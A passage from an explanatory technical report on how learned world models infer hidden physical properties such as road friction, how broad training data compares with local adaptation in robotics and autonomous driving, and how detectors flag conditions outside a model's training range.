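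They also estimated B for 130 unfamiliar cart-poles by applying the true dynamics of every training cart-pole to each one and keeping the smallest error. With over 100 transitions of context, the four-environment network's largest errors were close to B. As the number of training environments increased, the largest errors fell progressively below B, which a network that only picked the best stored match could not achieve. Longer training also pushed the four-environment network towards memorising. A copy saved early in training did better on unfamiliar cart-poles than the finished network, but worse on the four it was trained on.

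The second test used camera images from randomly generated mazes. The table shows the quality, in decibels, of images predicted one step ahead, first with one step of context and then with 10,000. An increase of 10 decibels means the squared error is a tenth as large.

| Training mazes | Steps per recording | Familiar mazes | Unfamiliar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100 | 19.47 → 21.77 | 18.01 → 19.63 |
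| 128 | 10,000 | 18.54 → 26.00 | 17.54 → 21.52 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 18.57 → 20.48 | 18.45 → 20.31 |
| 32,000 | 10,000 | 16.80 → 25.05 | 16.37 → 24.65 |

All four networks trained on the same number of images. With 10,000 steps of context in an unfamiliar maze, the network trained on long recordings of 32,000 mazes had about half the squared error of the one trained on long recordings of 128 mazes. With a single step of context, the 32,000-maze network was the worst of the four. A model that relies on context can therefore be least reliable just after it moves to a new environment.

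In a maze, much of the information in the context is the layout and the wall textures. Remembering these is different from estimating a physical property, so the cart-pole results are closer to the friction problem.

Updating a network's weights can damage its use of context. The researchers fine-tuned the best maze network on 40,000 recordings of 2,000 steps each from simulated houses. In unfamiliar houses, its image quality was 25.40 decibels with 1,000 steps of context but 23.94 with 10,000. They suspect the recordings were too short to preserve what the network had learned about long contexts.

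### Familiar rules in unfamiliar combinations

Recognition cannot fully explain a network's success in an environment that combines rules it was never trained on together. *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with MechanismGrid, a game in which hidden rules change how an agent responds to commands. One rule turns every command 90° clockwise, and another adds a wind that blows the agent one cell south. When both rules apply, the command "up" moves the agent one cell right and one cell down.

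The researchers trained world models on nine single rules, froze the weights, and tested the models on ten pairs of rules that had never occurred together in training. Accuracy in predicting the agent's next position rose from 31.6% without context to 69.3% with 256 transitions from random actions as context.

In a separate set of runs, the researchers altered the context to find out which information the models were using.

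| Context of 256 transitions | Prediction accuracy | Navigation success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Right rules, same map | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Right rules, different map | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rules, same map | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Each action moved to the next transition | 40.2% | 7.4% |
| Each outcome moved to the next transition | 29.2% | 6.5% |
| One transition repeated | 36.8% | 8.2% |
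| Transitions in reverse order | 69.1% | 42.3% |

Context from another map improved prediction just as much, so the models were using the consequences of actions rather than the scenery. Breaking the link between actions and outcomes removed the benefit for navigation, though context with mismatched actions still helped prediction slightly. Context from an environment with different rules was worse than none, so a system that keeps using old context after a move could perform worse than if it had discarded it.

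Reversing the order made no difference because these networks treat the context as an unordered set. This works when the rules stay fixed, but if a road becomes wet halfway through the context, the network cannot identify which half is recent.

Yan and colleagues also varied how much compute they used for training. From the smallest budget to the largest, the accuracy gained from 256 transitions grew by 34.5 percentage points in MechanismGrid and by 75.7 in KeyDoor, a similar game in which the agent must fetch a key. In MechanismGrid, however, the improvement in navigation success from context peaked at 45.9 points and then fell to 26.6 at the largest budget, even though training loss was far lower than at the start.

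The models were part of the problem, because the decline remained when the researchers gave the planner the true distances to the goal and a more reliable way to decode predictions. In five of six training runs that they followed closely, the latent prediction error on unseen pairs rose late in training while the error on single rules kept falling. In KeyDoor, the same help for the planner raised success to nearly 100% at the larger budgets, so the predictions there were good enough and the learned goal score was limiting navigation. Each budget had only one trained model, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

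### How far the estimates extrapolate

Three other systems use context to infer physical properties, but they differ in what they infer and how demanding their tests were. TrajWorld can be fine-tuned, but it can also work with frozen weights. DALI (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*) adds a context encoder to a world model used to train a policy on imagined transitions. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a context encoder to latent world models used for planning.

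| System | What varied | What it infers | Test on new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALI | Gravity with string length, or gravity with motor strength | A short vector from a window of recent steps | Gravity from 0.98 to 19.6 m/s², after training on 4.9 to 14.7 |
| TrajWorld | Gravity of a pendulum; friction, mass and other properties of a walker | No separate estimate; the network uses the earlier steps directly | Values withheld from training; cart-poles with two or three poles |
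| PhysiCalWorld | A block's centre of mass; joint damping; a table's bounciness; or a puck's mass, friction and air drag together | One vector from a short exploratory clip | 15 unseen settings per task; damping beyond the training range |

DALI had the hardest test. In one task, an agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Given readings of position and speed, DALI scored 0.949 when gravity and string length were within the training range and 0.372 when they were outside it. Without the context encoder, it scored about 0.20 outside the range, so the encoder nearly doubled the score, but the result was still poor. On a walking task with a less extreme change, this time in motor strength, DALI scored 0.781 outside the range, compared with about 0.75 without the encoder. Röder and colleagues call this zero-shot generalization because no weights change, although the encoder uses data from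 the target environment.

Recent history reduced TrajWorld's squared error to about a sixth for the pendulum and a third for the walker. A withheld value can lie between two that the model trained on, so these figures alone are not evidence of extrapolation. The model also sorts every reading into bins that span the range in its training data, so it cannot predict a reading outside that range.

PhysiCalWorld trained on 135 settings of each task. Adding its inferred vector to an existing world model raised planning success from 53% to 63% for pushing a block with an unknown centre of mass, from 44% to 80% for bouncing a ball into a cup, and from 27% to 56% for sliding a puck. Each success rate comes from 75 attempts.

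Both DALI and PhysiCalWorld sometimes did better outside the training range than models given the true physical values. In DALI's ball task, the better of two such models scored 0.278. In Luo and colleagues' arm task, the predictions of the model given the true damping got much worse once the damping left the training range, while PhysiCalWorld's worsened less. A network trained only on damping values from one interval may perform poorly when given a value outside it, even a correct one. Within the training range, the model given the true values planned successfully 87% of the time, compared with 61% for PhysiCalWorld.

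### Identifiability and gentle braking

All these methods need data that reveal the hidden parameter. A parameter is identifiable from a set of actions if different values of it would give different outcome probabilities. If two values give the same probabilities, no method can distinguish them using those actions, however much data is collected.

Braking is a clear case. A car that requests a deceleration r gets

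a = min(r, μg).

Friction limits braking to μg, which is about 6.9 m/s² on the dry road (μ = 0.7) and 3.4 m/s² on the slippery one (μ = 0.35). Both roads allow a gentle stop at 2 m/s², so a thousand such stops show only that μ is at least 0.2, which is little help in predicting an emergency stop.

All three procedures fail here, for different reasons. A fitted simulator matches the data equally well with any μ above 0.2, so the search may return the value it started from. A network trained on the dry road makes no error, so its weights do not change. A network with context relies on how often each kind of road occurred in training. If 10% of its training roads were slippery, the correct probability that this road is slippery is still 10% after a thousand gentle stops.

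With harder braking, the car can quickly tell the two roads apart. Suppose it requests 4 m/s² and its measurements of deceleration have a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². A reading of 3.4 m/s² is about seven times as probable on the slippery road as on the dry one. One such reading raises the probability that the road is slippery from 10% to about 45%, two raise it to 86%, and three to 98%.

Experiments with learned models are consistent with this. In MechanismGrid, accuracy was 36.8% when the context contained 256 copies of one transition and 69.1% when it contained 256 different transitions. Good average accuracy can also hide a failure to learn a rarely used rule. When the researchers withheld a rule that blocks sideways movement in every second row, context improved overall accuracy, but the models got worse at predicting the moves that the rule should have blocked, often predicting that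 the agent would pass through.

A model can sometimes predict motion without identifying every hidden property. A sliding puck slows at a rate μg + (k/m)v², where k describes air drag, m is the mass and v is the speed. Doubling both k and m leaves the slide unchanged, so a model can predict it perfectly without knowing either value. But the mass matters when a robot has to decide how hard to strike the puck, because a heavier puck may leave the gripper more slowly for the same strike.

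DALI may contain a similar mixture. When the researchers changed one number in its inferred vector, the imagined ball moved as if the string had become shorter and gravity stronger. The period of a small swing depends only on the ratio of string length to gravity, so telling the two apart also requires the ball's height, which shows how long the string is.

### Tyre slip and deliberate tests

Gentle braking is nearly, but not exactly, the same on the two roads. A braked wheel turns slightly more slowly than a freely rolling wheel would at the same car speed, and this difference, called slip, depends a little on friction even well below the limit of grip.

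The brush model, a standard simple tyre model, gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. If the braking force initially grows by 20% of the wheel load for each 1% of slip, then at a deceleration of 2 m/s² the slip is 1.14% on the dry road and 1.33% on the slippery one. At 50 km/h, this difference changes the tread speed by less than 0.1 km/h. Tyre wear or low pressure could easily cause an error of 0.6 mm in the assumed radius of a 300 mm wheel, which would have the same effect. A world model could use this cue only if it received precise wheel speeds and an independent measurement of the car's speed, and could separate the effect of friction from that of tyre condition.

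The cue gets stronger as the car approaches its grip limit. At 3 m/s², the slip is 1.8% on the dry road and 2.6% on the slippery one, a gap about four times as large. The car could learn a good deal by braking somewhat harder than usual without exceeding the grip of either road. But if the friction coefficient were 0.25, the limit would be 2.5 m/s², and braking at 3 m/s² would exceed it.

Deliberate tests also affect other people. Braking at 5 m/s² for 0.3 seconds slows a car by 1.5 m/s on the dry road, and the driver behind has no visible reason to expect it. In a bend, the tyres also need grip to corner, so a test could push the car off its line. Testing on an empty, straight road at low speed is safer. A full stop from 20 km/h takes only 2.2 m on the dry road and 4.5 m on the slippery one. However, wet roads usually offer less grip at higher speeds, so a slow test can overestimate the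 grip available when driving faster. It also measures only one stretch of asphalt, and Müller and Müller found large differences along a single dry route.

Luo and colleagues collected much of their context with random actions, and note that a clip without contact or motion contains no information about the dynamics. Random actions do no damage in a simulator, but a real robot arm could break the object it is testing. In an etching chamber, each test uses up a wafer and machine time. It also leaves fresh deposits on the walls, which slightly change the property the engineers wanted to measure.

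## Whether broad training data removes the need to adapt

Measuring a new environment requires test wafers, machine time or a hard stop in traffic. Training a model on enough different environments beforehand might make these measurements unnecessary.

The best argument that broad training data removes the need to adapt is that variety turns extrapolation into interpolation. Suppose a model receives the friction coefficient as an input and has trained on roads at 0.3 and 0.4, where a car stops from 50 km/h in 32.8 m and 24.6 m. A straight line between those two points gives 28.7 m for a road at 0.35, close to the true 28.1 m. The same line extended to 0.1, for bald tyres on a very wet day, gives 49 m, half the true distance. If the training roads ran from 0.1 to 1.05, the friction of nearly every real road would lie between two values from training, and a model could predict stopping distances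 well without having learned any physical law. The cart-pole experiments are consistent with this argument, since the network trained on 8,000 varied systems did best on unfamiliar ones.

The argument gets weaker as more properties vary. Suppose training covers 90% of the values that each of ten independent properties takes in the world. A new environment then falls within the training range on all ten only 35% of the time. This matters less if the model has learned the effect of each property separately, because it then doesn't need examples of every combination.

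### Domain randomization

Simulators gave roboticists an easy way to vary training data. Domain randomization means training across randomly varied simulator settings, in the hope that the real world will fall within the variation. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi evolved robot controllers in simulations that randomly varied whatever they modelled badly, so that the controllers could not come to depend on it. Josh Tobin and colleagues gave the method its present name in 2017. They trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

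A network loses nothing by learning to ignore texture, which is irrelevant to where an object is, but friction affects how far a vehicle travels before it stops. If a simulator draws the friction coefficient evenly from 0.1 to 1.05, and the model receives neither the coefficient nor any recent history, its best single prediction of the stopping distance from 50 km/h is 24.3 m. A model trained only on the dry road would correctly predict 14 m there.

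Later work therefore combined random dynamics with memory. In 2018, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues varied masses, friction and delays in a simulated puck-pushing task, and a policy with memory did better on the real robot than one without. OpenAI's robot hand, which manipulated a Rubik's cube in 2019, trained in simulations that grew more varied as it improved. Its network also had memory, and the researchers found signs that it adjusted to each environment during use. In these cases, varied training taught the networks to adapt rather than making adaptation unnecessary.

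### Two roads that look the same

The braking model that trained equally on the dry road (14 m to stop) and the slippery one (28 m) was wrong on both, because nothing in its inputs told them apart. If such a model predicts a stopping distance d, its average squared error is

½(d − 14)² + ½(d − 28)² = (d − 21)² + 49.

The best prediction is 21 m, which is 7 m wrong on both roads, and its mean squared error stays at 49 m² however many recordings the model trains on. The earlier figure was 18.7 m because that model averaged decelerations instead of distances. On the slippery road, a car that relies on the 21 m prediction is still moving at 25 km/h after that distance. If the training set had nine dry roads for every slippery one, the best prediction would be 15.4 m.

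The same averaging happens in driving policies. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an open recipe for training such policies, points out that at a fork in the road, the average of the correct paths runs between the lanes. Its planner can instead learn both paths and choose one, which works because either path is acceptable. On a road of unknown friction, however, only one stopping distance is correct, so a model that chooses between two equally likely distances will be wrong half the time.

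If the model instead assigned equal probability to both distances, a cautious planner would have to allow for 28 m on every road. With 14 m of clear road ahead, it could drive at only 35 km/h instead of 50, even on dry asphalt. It would need evidence about the particular road to justify the higher speed.

### More cities or more scenarios?

Broad datasets are usually also large, so it is hard to tell whether variety or volume produced a good result. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) compares driving world models trained on equal numbers of scenarios to separate the two effects. The models receive the positions, velocities and headings of a car and its 20 nearest road users, with no camera images. They encode the first 30 of 50 time steps and predict the latent state of the remaining 20. The study measures surprise, the mean squared difference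 between that prediction and the encoding of what actually happened.

The training data came from nuPlan, recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and from Argoverse 2, recorded in Miami and Austin. Jaiswal tested every model on 24,988 Argoverse scenarios held out from training.

| Training data | Scenarios | Surprise | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 63,000 | 0.273 ± 0.008 | 3 |
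| Mixed | 63,000 | 0.228 ± 0.015 | 3 |
| Argoverse 2 | 200,000 | 0.264 | 1 |
| Mixed, everything | 263,000 | 0.236 ± 0.009 | 3 |

At equal size, mixed training lowered surprise by 16.5%. Jaiswal concludes that geographic diversity matters more than volume, but the study's design can't really support that conclusion.

The biggest problem is that the mixed set contains data from the test cities. A random sample of the combined pool would be about three-quarters Argoverse, which is about 48,000 scenarios from Miami and Austin, while the nuPlan model trained on none from those cities. The comparison may therefore show mainly that local data helps. The nuPlan model's training also wasn't narrow. Jaiswal counts nuPlan as one geography, but it covers four cities on two continents and includes driving on both sides of the road.

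The measure is also doubtful, because each model's surprise is measured in its own latent space. If nothing fixes the scale of the latent vectors, shrinking them all by 9% would lower surprise by about as much as mixed training did, without improving any prediction. An encoder that gave every scenario the same latent state would produce zero surprise. Since the score is meant to pick out complicated scenarios, a lower average does not show that it picks them out better.

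The third row is only weak evidence for variety. Three times as much data from the test cities did worse than the small mixed set, but this result comes from a single run that became unstable after about 30 passes through the data, and Jaiswal did not tune the learning rate for it. The last row is a little more informative. Quadrupling the mixed data did not reduce surprise, which hints that volume alone had stopped helping.

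A cleaner experiment would train one model on scenarios from one city and another on the same number of scenarios from five cities, test both in a sixth, and measure the error in metres. The NAVSIM driving tests scored all models on one scale, but the four-city model was trained on far more data than the local models it beat.

### Large pretrained models tuned to a site

Another approach is to pretrain on as much variety as possible and then tune the model with a little local data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling*, did this with A2World, which generates video predicting the results of a robot's actions. They started from Cosmos-Predict2, a general video model, and trained it on about 2.16 million recorded trajectories from more than 20 types of robot. They described every arm's actions with the same seven numbers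 to make the recordings compatible. They then tuned the model for their own two-armed robot, for which they had about 2,000 trajectories.

The tuned model served as a simulator for testing robot policies. Over eight comparisons, success rates in the simulator had a correlation of 0.965 with those on the real robot. With only eight points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.81 to 0.99, and each real success rate comes from about 25 attempts. The correlation could also be high even if the simulator overestimated every policy's success rate. The result is still useful for ranking policies without running them all on a robot. But because the simulator had been tuned to the robot, the result is evidence for combining varied training data with adaptation.

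Huang and colleagues ran another test that better isolated the value of pretraining. They turned the model into a policy, fine-tuned it on the LIBERO set of simulated tasks, and tested it on those tasks and altered versions of them.

| Pretraining before tuning on LIBERO | Success on LIBERO | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General video only | 97.0% | 80.2% |
| Plus robot video with text descriptions | 97.4% | 85.8% |
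| Plus robot video with recorded actions | 98.6% | 88.5% |

Pretraining on robot actions added 1.6 percentage points on the familiar tasks and 8.3 on the altered ones, so it helped mainly when conditions changed. The largest gain was for new camera positions, from 53.2% to 74.2%. None of the seven kinds of change in this test alters an object's weight or friction, so the test does not show whether broad pretraining helps with hidden parameters like these.

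The Waymo World Model draws on even more varied data. Waymo built it on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, which was trained on a very large collection of videos, and then trained it further to produce the lidar data that Waymo's sensors would record. According to the company, this lets its engineers simulate events that its cars have never recorded, such as encounters with a tornado or an elephant. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video, such as one filmed in Norway, into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there.

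That could help a company entering a new region, since dashcam videos exist for places where it has never driven. But Waymo's February announcement contains no measurements of how well the simulations match real driving in a new place. Dashcams also don't record brake pressure, so their videos contain little information about how a car responds to the brakes.

### What companies needed in a new country

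Driving companies probably have the most varied data, and some say they can enter a new country with little or no data from that country. Their evidence is mostly about complete driving systems rather than world models, and comes from their own tests.

The most specific figures come from Wayve, a British company whose system learns to drive from recordings and does not need detailed maps. Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, a Wayve press release from March 2025, states that 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks, brought the system close to its British performance. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the system lagged at first without American data, then improved fivefold after 100 hours of it and 40-fold after 500. That is not much data for a new country, but the size of the improvement shows that the system still needed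 local data.

Wayve also reported that its first results in Germany, after training on British and American data, were three times as good as its first results in the US. The company credits the more diverse training. But Germans drive on the right, as Americans do, so the model had already been trained on driving on that side. A test in Germany of a model trained only on British data would show how much of the gain came from the American data.

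The figures for Japan are harder to interpret. EVMagz reports that Wayve's performance there doubled within a month using "only 1% locally collected data", but 1% would be 100 hours if the full dataset were 10,000 hours and 10,000 hours if it were a million. The doubling was on an internal metric, according to UKTN (2025).

Companies also use "zero-shot" in different ways. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes using a single model to drive in 90 cities without retraining. Wayve had no earlier data from about 13 of the cities (14%) and only sparse partner data from another 47%. Its own fleets had already collected data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so many of the new cities were in familiar countries. People supervised the 10,000 hours of driving, and Wayve does not say how often they had to intervene. A later company release, on the website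 of its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, raises the total to more than 500 cities and uses "zero-shot" to mean only that Wayve did no city-specific fine-tuning beforehand.

Nuro, an American company, makes a stronger claim. Sriram (2026) reported in March that its cars were driving in Tokyo although Nuro had not trained the system on any Japanese driving data. The cars had safety operators on board, and the system had first run in "shadow mode", in which it makes decisions without controlling the car. Eleven months earlier, in *Going Global* (2025), Nuro had announced a data collection programme in Japan. Both statements can be true if Nuro used the Japanese recordings only for testing, but those tests would still show engineers which local mistakes to fix. Nuro plans to add Japanese data to its training later.

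Waymo collects local data first. In Tokyo, taxi drivers from its partner Nihon Kotsu have driven its cars since April 2025 to collect data for adapting the system, as Waymo explained at an event there. Waymo (2026) says that it also started with manual driving in Sacramento. The company compares its system's driving with an established baseline in every new city and refines the system where necessary. Waymo (2025) says that the local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city". If so, variety in the training data is reducing the amount of adaptation needed but has not eliminated it.

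The difference between the companies may reflect what they are trying to prove as much as their models. Waymo provides half a million driverless rides a week, so it needs evidence that its system is safe in each city. Gathering that evidence would require some local driving even if the system never needed retraining. A supervised demonstration can tolerate mistakes that a driverless service can't. Even Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's system in Japan, was still assessing its approach to safety when it spoke to Reuters.

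Tesla wanted local data for China but couldn't use its own. In remarks quoted by Hetzner (2025), Elon Musk said that China did not allow Tesla to export its training video and the US government did not allow it to train in China. Tesla trained on internet videos of Chinese streets instead. Electrek describes the lack of Chinese fleet data as a major handicap, despite the billions of miles Tesla had recorded elsewhere.

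Claims about how much adaptation new vehicles need also vary. Waabi says its driving system worked on a new Volvo truck without new real-world or simulation data, while Wayve reported an eightfold improvement after 100 hours of data from a new vehicle. Without a common measure, these results can't be compared. In their September survey, Wang and colleagues still list transfer between machines as an open challenge for world models.

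### When added data makes a model worse

Negative transfer occurs when data from other environments makes a model perform worse in the target environment. For example, a model trained only on the slippery road correctly predicts 28 m, but adding an equal amount of dry-road data changes its prediction to 21 m.

Wayve reported the opposite for driving in general, finding that training on British, American and German data together improved performance in all three countries more than training on local data alone. The two results are compatible. Camera images usually show which country the car is in, through road signs and the side of the road traffic drives on, so a model can learn different behavior for each country and share the rest. It can't do this for two roads that look the same but differ in friction.

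Whether to rely on broad or local data also depends on how much local data there is. Suppose stopping distances in a new city have a standard deviation of 3 m, and a model trained elsewhere gets their average wrong by 0.5 m. The average of n local stops has a typical error of 3/√n metres, so it matches the broad model at 36 stops and is more accurate beyond that. Averaging the two estimates at 36 stops reduces the typical error to 0.35 m. If the broad model is off by 7 m, however, a single local stop usually gives a better estimate, and averaging the two estimates after 36 stops would raise the error from 0.5 m to about 3.5 m. Broad data is therefore most useful when the new environment is similar to the old ones and local data is scarce, but the company has to know whether the environments are similar.

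Real cases of negative transfer are harder to establish. One candidate is the injection-moulding model, which pretraining made worse for one of its two products. Another comes from the A2World experiments on a real two-armed robot. The version pretrained on robot video with text descriptions did worse than the general video model on four of five measures, even after both had been tuned. Its error in the motion of the generated video was 16% higher than the general model's, while the error of the version pretrained with recorded actions was 10% lower. A text such as "lift the box" fits many different movements, so a model may learn little from it about what a particular movement does. However, the general model lacked some of A2World's other components, so the pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

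Huang and colleagues also expected datasets with different camera arrangements to conflict, so they drew each training batch from a single dataset. They do not report how much this helped.

More recordings can also strengthen a policy's reliance on the car's current speed. Most driving is uneventful, so predicting that the speed will stay the same works quite well, but a policy that does this may brake too late when the car ahead slows down. To discourage this, KE:SAI withheld the car's speed until the network had learned to interpret images. Its policy trained on about 1,800 hours of public data and did better in the AlpaSim simulator than Alpamayo 1, for which NVIDIA used 80,000 hours. About seven of the 1,800 hours came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, so this small amount of target data may have helped.

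## Detecting that a model is outside the conditions it learned

Broad training data helps most when a new environment resembles the training environments, so a company needs a way to notice when a new environment doesn't. Engineers can't check every stretch of road or every wafer by hand, so an automatic detector scores each situation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### Randomness and ignorance

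Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much data a model trains on, such as a half-metre variation between repeated hard stops on the same dry road caused by small bumps. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and the right data can remove it. For example, a model trained only on town driving has epistemic uncertainty about a stop from 110 km/h.

The boundary between reducible uncertainty and randomness depends on what the model receives. Khan and Šiljak point out that a quantity a model cannot work out from its inputs behaves like randomness for that model, even if the uncertainty could in principle be removed. For the braking model trained on both roads, the choice between 14 m and 28 m is effectively random, but it would not be if the model received the friction coefficient.

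A network can output a standard deviation along with each prediction, but it learns that number from the source recordings too. Suppose the dry-road model predicts that full braking lowers the car's speed by 0.69 m/s per step, with a standard deviation of 0.03 m/s. On the slippery road, the speed falls by only 0.34 m/s per step, almost 12 standard deviations from the prediction. The model still outputs a standard deviation of 0.03 m/s because none of its inputs has changed.

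Unfamiliar inputs also cause overconfidence, because training fits a network's outputs, including its uncertainty estimate, to the recordings and leaves them unconstrained everywhere else. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists this overconfidence as a general tendency of single networks and suggests training several.

### Disagreement, distance and surprise

To measure disagreement, engineers train several networks on the same task with different starting weights and usually different random samples of the recordings. They then give every network the same state and action and use the spread of the predictions as the score. The predictions spread out where data are scarce, because the networks extrapolate differently there instead of fitting the same points. Three networks trained on town driving might predict stopping distances of 55, 68 and 90 m from 110 km/h, but they would all predict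 about 14 m from 50 km/h, whether or not the road is slippery.

Distance measures how far an input lies from the training data. If the training speeds averaged 40 km/h with a standard deviation of 10 km/h, then 50 km/h is one standard deviation from the mean and 110 km/h is seven. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many inputs and accounts for correlations between them. Like disagreement, distance can be computed before the machine acts, so a planner can use it to reject a plan. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) fits an ellipsoid around familiar latent states and restricts the planner to states inside it.

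Surprise is the gap between what a model predicts and what then happens. (Jaiswal's comparison of training sets used average surprise.) One step of full braking on the slippery road produces a gap of 0.35 m/s, even though the camera image looks the same as on the dry road. This gap appears only when the car brakes hard enough to reach the limit of its grip.

| Change | Disagreement | Distance | Surprise |
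|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway speeds after training in town | Usually rises | Rises | Rises only if the predictions are wrong |
| New lighting, same physics | May rise, a false alarm | May rise, a false alarm | May rise if the model predicts images or latent states |
| Lower friction, same image | No change | No change | Rises after a hard stop |

Disagreement and distance may still react later, if the lower friction leads to unfamiliar states such as a car sliding sideways.

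### Tests with changed physics

Khan and Šiljak made all of these measurements on Push-T, the simulated task with the T-shaped block, using three networks. They compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the change, and a value of 2 in the table means the quantity doubled.

| Change during the run | Error in the block's position | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
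| Contact friction raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Unexpected shove | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, disagreement fell by about a quarter while the error almost tripled. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, compared with 5% of runs in which nothing had changed. At the moment of the shove, the surprise alarm went off in 85% of runs and the disagreement alarm in 6%. Two steps later, after the networks had received images of the displaced block, disagreement was 26% below normal. New lighting, which did not change the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

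A separate classifier could partly distinguish the slippery floor from the normal one using the same three frames, so the images did contain some evidence of the change. But when the researchers removed all signs of motion from the earlier frames, the prediction error barely changed. In training, the block had moved only while the pusher touched it, so using its earlier motion would not have improved the networks' predictions. If none of the networks use that evidence, it can't make their predictions differ, so Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more varied ensemble would help.

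Disagreement was more useful for identifying difficult situations on the normal floor. Its rank correlation with the error was 0.56 one step ahead but fell to 0.22 by 15 steps. The study covers one task, and its networks received about 5% as much training as the publicly released model, so the alarm rates could change with better-trained networks.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports a similar failure with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as in training once it entered a marked area. The disagreement score was no higher inside the area than outside, and it stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. But the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the area.

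Disagreement may also become misleading over long rollouts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started a type of recurrent world model from unfamiliar states and found that its imagined rollouts could drift back towards familiar ones. Disagreement then shrank even though the predictions had departed from the real motion. Part of the evidence for the drift comes from plots of selected runs, which they treat as tentative. Khan and Šiljak did not find this drift in their model, where disagreement kept growing over 50 steps but ranked the errors poorly.

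*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) has the broadest comparison, covering fifteen detectors in six simulated environments. The ranking score in the table is roughly the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a step after a fault than to a step from a fault-free run, so guessing gives 0.5.

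| Detector | Ranking score | False alarm rate when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Average delay at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53 steps |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27 steps |
| Prediction error of one model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 12 steps |
| ACTI, the paper's method | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11 steps |

ACTI compares how probable each transition is under a model that predicts forwards and one that predicts backwards. The backward model added nothing measurable, and Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler forward version, which is a refined measure of surprise. It probably outperforms plain prediction error because it compares each score with the normal score at that point in a run and averages over 20 steps.

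These results are weaker evidence about friction than they seem, because three of the four faults behind the table corrupt the recorded observations and the fourth is a stuck actuator. An old sensor reading looks normal on its own, and delayed observations, tested separately, were hard for every method. ACTI scored only about 0.68 on them in two environments.

### Rejecting faulty sensor readings by surprise

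High surprise can mean that either the model or a sensor is wrong. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026) assume the sensor is wrong and use surprise to decide which readings to ignore. Their main model, DreamerV3, makes two estimates of the current latent state, one from the past alone and one that also uses the new readings. Surprise is the divergence between the two.

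With several sensors, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the surprise for each sensor on its own.
2. Rank the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Remove them one at a time in that order, computing the surprise again each time.
4. Use the estimate with the lowest surprise.

This takes at most 14 evaluations for seven sensors, whereas testing every combination would take 128. The researchers also removed sensors at random during training, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself be surprising.

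Experiments in the CARLA driving simulator corrupted up to five of the car's views with noise, glare, unstable brightness or delay. The ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the agent that rejected sensors with surprising readings usually lost only a little. Delayed images lowered every agent's score.

With a single camera, the method measures the model's error in reconstructing the image. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the method cleans the image and checks it again. If the image still fails, the agent ignores it and relies on the model's predictions until an image passes. This version scored best on a four-lane driving task under every kind of corruption tested. Applied to Cosmos, a video model, it raised the average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810 when 75% of the input was corrupted. That test used one scene of a robot pouring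 liquid, and the score measures how good the video looks, not whether the physics is right.

The appendix to an earlier version of *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) shows the risk of training a detector on known faults. With a classifier trained to reject images with random noise, the average driving score was 572 under that noise and −578 under glare. With a detector based on surprise, the average scores were 242 and 100. Scores varied widely between runs, but the classifier clearly failed under glare.

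The multi-sensor tests always left at least one sensor intact, and an agent that ignores its only camera drifts further from reality the longer the fault lasts. A more basic limit is that the multi-sensor method assumes the model's prediction is right. On a slippery road, every working sensor correctly shows that the car is still moving, contrary to the model's prediction, and the method would favour the sensors that show this movement least. The single-camera version might avoid this mistake because its check ignores the past and tests only whether the image looks normal. A system with several sensors could also distinguish a broken camera, which disagrees with the other sensors, from a slippery road, where the sensors agree with one another but not with the model.

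### Setting intervals from past errors

An alarm gives a yes or no, but a planner often needs to know how wrong a prediction might be. Conformal prediction sets intervals from a model's past errors on recordings that it did not train on, without assuming that the model is accurate or that its errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose the errors in nine predicted stopping distances were

0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 m.

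The next error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has a one in ten chance of being the largest. An interval of 14 ± 1.4 m therefore contains the next stopping distance with a probability of at least 90%. For 80%, the eighth smallest error gives 14 ± 1.1 m. In general, with n past errors and a permitted miss rate α, the half-width is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

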